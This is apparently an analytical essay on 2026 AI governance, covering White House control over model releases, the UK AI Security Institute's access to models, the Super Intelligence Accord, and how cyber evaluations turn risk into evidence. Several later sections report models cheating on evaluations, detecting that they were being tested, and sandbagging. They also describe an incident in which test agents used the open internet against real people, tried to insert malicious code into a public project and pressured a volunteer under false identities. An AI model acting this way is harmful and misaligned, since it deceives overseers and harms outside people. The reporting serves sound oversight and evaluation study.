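In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, which The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes as a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities. The June order had called for one. According to CNBC's sources, as Quartz and The Next Web report them, Anthropic and OpenAI would also need Washington's approval under Gold Eagle for every partner that got early access to a new model. The companies had previously chosen those partners themselves. A White House official denied this, saying that the government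 does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The text of the order partly supports each side. Its passage on the clearinghouse covers finding and fixing software flaws and doesn't mention access to models. A separate passage, part of the voluntary framework, lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". If CNBC's sources are right, officials had combined the two and gone from collaborating on the choice of partners to approving it. The official may also have been narrowly right, since no published rule required a company to ask. But after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously. No public case from that summer shows a company refusing one, so the consequences of a refusal are unknown.

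The 60 days for designing the framework ran out on 1 August, and the government announced nothing. Three days later officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finish the review process. TechCentral.ie, citing Axios, says the process would apply only to closed models, which stay under their developers' control. Open models, which anyone can download, would be exempt, probably so that American developers could keep up with Chinese ones. For safety this is the wrong way round. Testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall them, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that the country still had no predictable process in law and that the plan "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

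### Models kept from AISI

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations but not to AISI. The company said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access, including to international partners. On 24 September Politico gave at least part of the background, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

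A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also said the government was entitled to go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

The security reason makes sense for a model that can find flaws in software, because defenders need time to fix them. But it supports keeping the model from people who might attack American systems, and AISI wanted it for testing. The official spoke of AISI as one of the partners waiting for a powerful product, and gave no weight to its work as an examiner whose findings help make that product safer. This was interessement in Callon's sense, because the Office of the National Cyber Director had put itself between AISI and the companies and given AISI a different role.

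The argument from nationality has some precedent. At Bletchley in 2023, governments accepted a larger role in testing only for models developed in their own countries. AISI had gone well beyond that by being useful to foreign companies. It is hard to check whether the policy covered every model. AISI had seen earlier Mythos models before release, though American agencies may have seen them first.

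It is also unclear which models the companies held back. Stan names only Mythos 5.1, and says Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had all launched on 22 September. If that is right, AISI was waiting for special access to products that were already on the market. It could still have tried them as a customer, but it would have lost the chance to report flaws before launch, and perhaps access to the versions without safeguards that companies had given it in the past. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg, and there is no public confirmation that OpenAI withheld anything.

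On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. The reasons for the change are not public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the gap between the two newspaper stories, but the interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 before the first story appeared.

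The reversal was good news for AISI, but it had both lost and regained access through decisions made in Washington. According to the report, American developers could now share models with the British "without running afoul" of the administration, which implies that they had needed its consent. The clause that British ministers tabled that month, on inspecting AI companies anywhere in the world, might not solve this problem, because an American company could face a British legal duty to hand over a model and an American request to keep it in the United States.

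### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump chose a different kind of check for his own country. On 29 September, while the request about AISI still stood, he and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

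1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls as well.
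4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The third layer is roughly the outside examiner Hogarth called for in 2023, but he was offering a state body for the job. Under the Accord, companies seem able to choose their own evaluators, and TechSpot found no duty to publish the results and no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

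The Accord's six signatories also differ from the five companies that signed agreements with CAISI. Microsoft, which signed with CAISI in May, is not part of the Accord, and Meta and Nvidia signed only the Accord.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Five days later the Force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, though The Straits Times mentions no legal basis for this requirement. The Force does not include CISA, a joint lead in the June order. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that without CISA the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

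CAISI moved closer to the White House in the same weeks. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move there would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring it more prominence and money. CAISI's budget was still about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News.

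On 20 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Cairncross had lost his job. His chosen successor, Kirsten Davies, needed Senate confirmation, and Clayton would run the office in the meantime, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). By the end of the month, the country's intelligence chief was also in charge of its AI task force and the office that had asked companies to keep models from AISI.

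On 3 December the Force met the six companies and agreed dates for the Accord. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The officials she lists at the meeting are Clayton, his three vice-chairs and Kratsios, none of whom works for CAISI.

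### Several passage points at once

The companies accepted the problem that the June order stated, but the White House can't take much credit for that. Anthropic had already treated hacking as the main danger in April, when it restricted Mythos Preview, and the order's "trusted partners" closely resemble the group Anthropic had picked for itself. If there was any translation, Anthropic translated the government. OpenAI agreed about the danger but disliked the remedy. Sacks saw a different problem. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model close to the American frontier in July, he wrote that tying American companies down was "how you lose the AI race".

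For a few weeks that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had no other route to a full release of their best models. This is the clearest case so far of a passage point that was in fact obligatory, and it depended on a power over exports and the threat of using it. It was also narrow, because developers of open models could avoid it and Chinese companies were never subject to it. AISI was in a much weaker position. Anthropic released at least one model without AISI's involvement and suffered no visible penalty, and AISI needed the US government's agreement to get early access to American models.

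Both companies kept to their roles even when it was against their interests. Anthropic had two flagship models offline, and OpenAI accepted a release it had not wanted. The government was less reliable. It missed its own deadline, changed the leadership of CAISI and the cyber office, and reversed its request about AISI within weeks of the first report. Companies can't easily plan around a review process that keeps changing, which was part of Rasser's complaint.

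It is hardest to say who spoke for the models. In May CAISI seemed to, but it stopped publishing, and the NSA's tests are secret. The White House denied approving releases at all, so it could hardly vouch for them in public. Some of the institutes' allies wanted them to have a larger role. Budd asked for CAISI's reports to be brought back, and ABC News notes that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The quarrel was over who should see the models first, and nobody in Washington is on record as disputing AISI's findings.

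The institutes never had the power to stop a release, so it would be misleading to say that the passage point moved from them to the White House. CAISI lost its public voice and its place as the main contact on cyber risk, and AISI lost the assurance that companies could decide whether to give it access. By December, a company that wanted to release a powerful closed model might have to deal with the Commerce Department over exports, the NSA over whether the model was "covered", the White House over early partners, and an auditor of its own choosing. It might still go to CAISI or AISI to find out what was wrong with the model. Star and Griesemer's objection to Callon, that several passage points can exist at once, fits this arrangement better than an account with a single winner.

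Some of this will become clearer fairly soon:

- If a company declines a federal request, launches anyway and hears nothing more, the White House's account of a voluntary system is right. If an export order follows, CNBC's sources were closer to the truth.
- The auditors that the six companies hire by 31 December will show whether the institutes still matter to the Accord. Private firms that report only to boards would be a rival passage point. Auditors who rely on CAISI's or AISI's tests would strengthen the institutes, even though the Accord doesn't mention them.
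- The next model with a large jump in hacking ability will test the October reversal. If AISI gets it at the same time as the American agencies, the reversal was real. If AISI again has to wait until they have finished, the queue has survived.
- The framework that was due on 1 August and the wording of the September request would show how much of the system officials ever wrote down. A record of the models the NSA has designated would show whether its threshold decided anything, or whether officials acted case by case.

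## How tests turn a definition of risk into evidence

Most of the disputes of 2026 were about who should see a new model and when. Once testers have the model, they still have to decide what to measure, and a danger that nobody measures has little chance of changing what a company or government does. A worry about AI usually becomes evidence in five steps:

1. Somebody states a threat, for example that a model could copy itself beyond its operators' reach.
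2. Researchers build a task that stands for the threat.
3. They run a model on the task, after deciding how much computing it may use, which tools it gets and whether its safeguards are on.
4. They publish a score.
5. A company cites the score to justify a decision about its product, or a minister cites it to justify a policy.

The worry about self-copying, which AISI's founding document listed, has gone through at least the first four. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) meant to detect the ability to self-copy as it emerges.

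The second step, choosing the tasks, matters most. Testers cannot responsibly set a model loose to see whether it escapes, so they pick smaller tasks that an escaping model would presumably have to manage. Anyone can quote the resulting score, but disputing the choice of tasks requires a detailed technical argument.

### Inspect and the Trends Report

AISI runs its tests on software called Inspect, which it released in April 2024 for anyone to use and change. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of problems, a procedure by which the model works on them, and a scorer that marks the result. The scorer can be a simple check for the right answer, or another model that follows marking instructions. AISI added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024. It later released a toolkit for sealing agents off from other computers and Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing the long records that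 agents leave behind. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.)

Callon would probably have counted Inspect as a device of interessement. Small evaluators and new institutes get free software that would otherwise take them months to build, and AISI can rerun their tests and compare the results with its own. METR, a non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, adopted Inspect, as did Apollo Research. Users don't have to share AISI's view of the danger, since they can also use Inspect to test for racial bias. But every test needs a scorer, so its author has to state in advance what a bad result looks like, which is much easier for some harms than for others.

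AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, summarises two years of evaluations for people who will never run a test. Callon's researchers turned their observations of larvae into tables and curves that fitted in a briefcase, and the report makes AISI's test results similarly portable. A minister has no time to read the records of hundreds of test runs, but can easily repeat that some capability doubles every few months.

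One such doubling time concerns hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains the method. AISI takes a set of self-contained security tasks and assigns each one the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all of them and calculates the model's "time horizon", the length of task it could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

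AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would make it 5.9 times as long. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends.

By that point the tests were close to the limit of what they could measure. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap lets AISI compare models, but it makes the best ones look weaker than they are. AISI discloses this, but a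 politician who quotes the doubling time is unlikely to mention the token limit.

METR had introduced time horizons for software engineering in 2025. AISI calculates that METR's figures imply the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both organisations measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. AISI itself notes that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly and easily finish others that people find hard.

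### The cyber ranges in 2026

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can see how far a model gets with an intrusion. Ranges are harder than self-contained tasks because the model has to link dozens of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completion in April. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview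 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had got inside, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which did better on The Last Ones and completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial site. AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path in the earlier ranges for models to find, but its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no planted path.

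| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts completed | Token limit or median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
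| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | $429 and 42.6 hours |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 and 15.4 hours |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the December figures on time and cost. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

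His surprise is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that AISI did not design Zero Energy to produce an alarming headline. But five months of work produced a range that challenged models only briefly. Once a model completes a range in every run, success rates cannot show whether the next model is better, so AISI will have to compare models by time and cost or build another range.

Several test conditions limit what the result means. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not reflect performance in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards matter because Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests, where people or programs try to persuade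 a model to help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. The range score is therefore closer to an estimate of what somebody could do with the model if the safeguards failed.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's safety framework has two upper levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against "hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". GPT-5.6 Sol was at High. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical.

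In mid-November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it Critical. AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and on 1 December it announced that its results supported the rating for both Astra models. The NCSC used the occasion to tell organisations to reassess their resilience. So the Zero Energy score went through all five steps within three weeks of the test.

The result supports the second route to Critical better than the first. Both models took over a hardened network on their own, but one simulated network can't represent many real ones, and nobody was defending this one. Irregular, a private firm that tests models for AI companies, had reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened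 ones. Both findings may be right, because each tester decides what "hardened" means and how long a model may keep trying, and anyone who cites either finding also relies on those decisions.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and applied it to its own models before AISI published anything. If the test is whether others accept the problem as stated, AISI looks more like the party that accepted it here. But OpenAI also got an outside assessment, which it could not supply itself. When a company announces that its product is dangerously capable, people suspect marketing. In June, the independent research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models because sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. The sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI found that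 the jump in exploiting flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A finding from AISI carries some weight against that kind of suspicion, which is roughly the service Hogarth proposed in 2023.

### Private evaluators

AISI shares this work with organisations that have no official standing, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. These organisations depend on developers to different degrees. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to test unreleased models and has accepted free use of released ones. Irregular calls developers its customers in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The confidential contracts that Brundage and colleagues described usually govern such work.

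The evaluators and the institutes also share people and tools. In 2024 Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center originally housed METR, became head of AI safety at the American institute. AISI has worked with Irregular on how much computing power a fair cybersecurity test needs, paid Epoch AI to interview researchers about automating AI research, and offered bounties for new tests.

The evaluators enrolled the state through their ideas. ARC Evals was testing whether AI models could copy themselves before AISI existed, and METR devised the time-horizon measure that AISI now uses to assess models' hacking ability. AISI later enrolled the evaluators as users of Inspect and as paid contributors. Both sides changed what they did, but neither had to give up much because they had agreed about the danger from the start. Their alliance is therefore weak evidence that AISI persuaded anyone.

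AI companies can interrupt outside testing of their models. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gone beyond the limits of a test, and blamed a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup. According to WDEZ, the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI announced a review of its terms for outside testers, covering when they may have internet access or lowered safeguards, how they must isolate a model, and when they must stop. It also offered to bring national institutes, evaluators and other companies together to agree on common practices. These were sensible reactions to real mistakes, but they also show that a company whose models are being tested can change the terms of testing at short notice.

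In December 2025, METR and several other organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which aims to set minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for outside tests. A common standard makes it easier for an evaluator to turn down poor terms, because the company can't simply switch to a less demanding evaluator. But this works only if the evaluators that companies use adopt the standard, and only the companies can grant the access it requires.

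### Can the scores speak for the models?

AISI's own work gives several reasons for caution about treating a score as a fair account of how a model behaves.

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating here means passing a task in a way the testers did not intend. A model that does this may lack the skill the task was meant to measure, so its score may overstate its ability. Testers can catch some cases by reading the records of what the model did, but these are very long, which is one reason AISI builds tools to analyse them.

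A model may also detect signs that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. If models behave differently when their surroundings look like a test, good behaviour in tests reveals less about how they behave in ordinary use. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

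These problems affect some results more than others. Completing a cyber range is fairly strong evidence of ability, because the model did take over the network, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence, since a larger token budget or a newer version of the model may succeed, as happened within weeks in the second round of Mythos Preview tests. Tests of how a model tends to behave are the least reliable, because a model that recognises the test can make itself seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

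The worst failure of a test so far happened at AISI itself, where security staff noticed on 28 July 2026 that unusual data was leaving a research system during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, an agent used the open internet to act against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

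AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access, had no system for watching the test as it ran, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in its instructions also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the rules. That mistake does not fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the situation was fictional.

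AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. By then AISI had tightened internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and changed how it designs them. It had also arranged for METR to review the incident, although the two were still working out the scope. In November Australia's cyber security authorities issued guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, which warns testers not to rely only on instructions to a model or on its built-in safeguards.

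In September AISI also turned the incident into a measurement, building simulations to see how often models would attempt a similar attack without permission. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports the result for OpenAI's newest model at the time, which was higher than for the company's earlier models. The figure is less firm than its decimal point suggests, because it measures how often the behaviour occurred in scenarios AISI had written. AISI had already said of the July incident that it did not know how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

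This case resembles the one at St Brieuc, where the collectors filled in one season and then stayed empty. In both cases, the people making the claim had also built the apparatus, and the result depended on conditions they did not fully control. An analyst might call the agents' conduct dissidence, since they did not keep to the role the test gave them.

But the comparison fails in several ways. AISI has had the opposite difficulty, because newer models have mostly scored higher and its tests saturate too quickly. It can rerun a test within days, if the company still allows access, without waiting for the next spawning season. The larvae did not pick up information about the collector, as OpenClaw did about its sandbox, nor did they leave the bag to put pressure on fishermen. The agents' refusal was also unusual, because they seem to have broken the rules to pursue the goal AISI had set them.

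The two cases differ most in what happened to the allies. Callon's researchers lost theirs, whereas OpenAI was again giving AISI a model with the cyber safeguards off by November, after AISI had disclosed its own failure. This is good evidence that others accept AISI as a spokesperson, but it covers only one company. Outsiders would find AISI's claims harder to check, since few people outside AISI and OpenAI can obtain the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that took over Zero Energy.

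### Harms without a finish line

A scorer can tell whether a model has taken over a simulated network. Many other harms don't happen at one identifiable moment. If a lender's software treats applicants from one district slightly worse than others, each decision may look reasonable on its own, and the damage appears only across thousands of them. If people gradually come to rely on a chatbot for news, the effect may be too small to notice in any one conversation.

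Context also makes testing harder, because the same advice can help one person and hurt another who is ill or in debt. A tester therefore has to represent the person and the setting as well as the model. Models also go out of date before slow harms can be studied. In 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy for two generations of OpenAI's Astra at once, so a two-year study of either would probably describe a model that few people still used.

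AISI has tried to measure some of these harms anyway, often by studying people as well as models. It lists experiments on persuasion and a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters who use them for political information. A pilot with the government's Future of Work Unit examined whether AI makes workers more productive. Another project measured how much a text model could help a criminal in three detailed fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The RealityTest benchmark checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in text and speech across five languages. In a joint exercise in 2025, several countries' institutes tested agents for fraud and for leaking sensitive information in nine languages, and had people check the scores other models had given.

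AISI has also looked for evidence outside the laboratory. It analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to learn what agents are used for, and it offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on risks to society. Such work can reveal problems that testers didn't think to simulate, but it usually can't identify one model as the cause, so it gives a company less to act on before a launch.

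These projects are useful, but each measures something narrower than the concern behind it. A study can show whether a voter believes more false statements after talking to a chatbot, but not how five years of such conversations affect an electorate. The productivity pilot measures what workers gain from AI but provides little evidence about who loses a job. None of this work yields a figure as easy to quote as 12 out of 12, so evidence can accumulate faster for dangers suited to testing than for others, even if nobody has decided that they matter more.

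Researchers can test for a diffuse harm by measuring a convenient substitute, but the substitute can hide the harm. The American care-allocation model used the cost of past treatment to stand for illness. A test that did the same could have given the model an excellent score and missed its bias.

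## Which risks stayed in the British and American remits and which were dropped

A harm that is hard to score can go unevaluated without anyone deciding to drop it. Ministers can also remove a harm deliberately by changing an institute's remit. In February 2025 the British science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that AISI would not focus on bias, which its founding document had listed as a subject for evaluation. Four months later the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, rewrote his own institute's remit and added the study of foreign rivals' models.

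### What the official texts cover

The table compares five official accounts of the institutes' work: AISI's founding document, its February 2024 approach to evaluations, Kyle's statements on the change of name, the Frontier AI Trends Report, and Lutnick's June 2025 statement. The codes are an interpretation. A risk is "central" if officials made it a main area of work or a leading example of one, "mentioned" if it comes up only in passing or as part of another risk, "excluded" if officials wrote that the institute would not focus on it, and "absent" if the text does not refer to it. A dash means that no code was assigned, which is different from "absent".

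| Risk | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2024 | UK, February 2025 | UK, December 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Loss of control | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central | Absent |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and similar crime | Absent | – | Central | – | Absent |
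| Manipulation | Central | Mentioned | – | Central | Mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Central | Mentioned | Excluded | – | Absent |
| Work | Mentioned | – | – | – | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Mentioned | – | – | – | Absent |
| Environment | Absent | – | – | – | Absent |
| Rivalry with foreign models | Absent | – | – | – | Central |

Hacking and weapons remained central to both institutes' remits through changes of government and name. Most of the changes involve risks lower in the table, and some came before either institute changed its name.

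Labour disruption and the concentration of power were the earliest risks to be dropped. In her foreword to AISI's founding document, Michelle Donelan warned that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology and could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". Neither risk became part of the four areas that officials expected AISI to evaluate. Donelan seems to have raised them without giving anyone the job of investigating them.

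The UK government's founding document also had a wider scope than AISI's later practice suggests. It covered general-purpose models as well as narrow AI built for a specific task, "if the narrow system has high potential for harm". The American program that underestimated how ill Black patients were would arguably have qualified. Two years later, techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) described evaluations of more than 30 models, primarily general-purpose language models. Narrow systems may have been among the rest, but they were clearly not the priority. No minister had announced this change.

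AISI's first published test results were also narrower than its plans. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the tests it ran in April 2024 covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Effects on society, one of the four areas in the founding document, were missing from these headline results nine months before the change of name. Published results are an imperfect guide to AISI's work, because it withheld detailed findings in case people used them to manipulate the tests. Companies could still learn from them. In February 2024 the trade body techUK (2024) told its members that AISI's updates offered insight into which risks it was prioritising, and suggested that they build those insights into their own development work, which in May would have meant working on hacking and pathogens.

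Three other official texts don't suit this kind of coding. The American institute's strategic vision of May 2024 was organised around weaknesses in the science of testing, such as missing metrics and poor coordination, rather than a list of dangers, which makes it harder to say what the Trump administration removed. The order of September 2026 that adopted the term "Super Intelligence" concerns vocabulary, and AISI's statement of October 2026 concerns how companies develop models.

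### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

Kyle announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference and a few days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. He cited the focus on security risks and also said that public confidence about security would help the government use AI for economic growth.

In the press release, Kyle insisted that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the first and third columns of the table, where bias goes from central to excluded, but it fits the April 2024 results better. If AISI had been doing little on bias, Kyle could rule it out without cancelling much. This matters for the exclusion view because the table alone suggests that a minister pushed bias aside in 2025, whereas on this account AISI's own choices would have mostly excluded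 it before Kyle made that official.

Kyle also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which the founding document does not mention. He most likely had an American audience in mind. Republicans had come to associate "AI safety" with censorship, and on the same day in Munich the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European governments over free speech.

AISI then changed its own wording. Opinio Juris found that the institute's public materials had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and no longer referred to "unequal outcomes" or harm to individual welfare. They had also replaced a phrase about public accountability with one about keeping the public safe and secure. The word "resilience" suggests a shift from studying what AI does to people, including people whom a lender or employer treats unfairly, to studying whether society can withstand a shock.

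But Opinio Juris goes too far in concluding that both institutes now deal only with security risks. It defines security as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious actors. The British government used almost the same definition in 2023, when it separated security from safety and put both within AISI's scope. By those definitions, using a model to make a pathogen is a safety problem, because the harm comes from the AI and nobody has attacked it. Most of what Kyle called security in 2025 was therefore what his predecessors had called safety. He kept the safety risks that usually involve an enemy or a criminal, as well as loss of control, which involves neither.

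### Two new names in Washington

Lutnick renamed the American institute on 3 June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never imposed standards, since its agreements with companies were voluntary, so the complaint makes more sense as a rejection of the previous administration's general approach to AI.

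His instructions for the new centre were more specific. It would evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would assess American and adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It would also look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and represent American interests against foreign regulation that Lutnick considered burdensome.

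The word "demonstrable" sets a high bar, because nobody can demonstrate a risk before studying it. Opinio Juris makes this objection about social and psychological harms, but it applies to loss of control too. AISI's founding mission was to minimise surprise, which requires looking for dangers nobody has demonstrated yet. The two institutes were testing many of the same models for the same weapons risks, but their governments had given them nearly opposite instructions about how to treat risks that lacked evidence.

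Lutnick did not list exclusions as Kyle had, but other documents show more clearly what the administration wanted removed. According to Opinio Juris, NIST told scientists who worked with the centre to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risk. That framework covers far more than frontier models, so the change to the centre's remit was part of a wider one.

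The word "bias" stayed in use, but its meaning changed. Before 2025, American officials who worried about bias mostly had in mind systems that treated some groups of people worse than others, such as a hiring program that rejects applicants because of their race. The new concern was political bias, which does not cover that kind of discrimination. An executive order quoted by Opinio Juris called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

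The second renaming began with Trump, who ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, traces the idea to a speech at the United Nations a week earlier, where Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The White House also said the old name implied that the tools merely copy human thinking.

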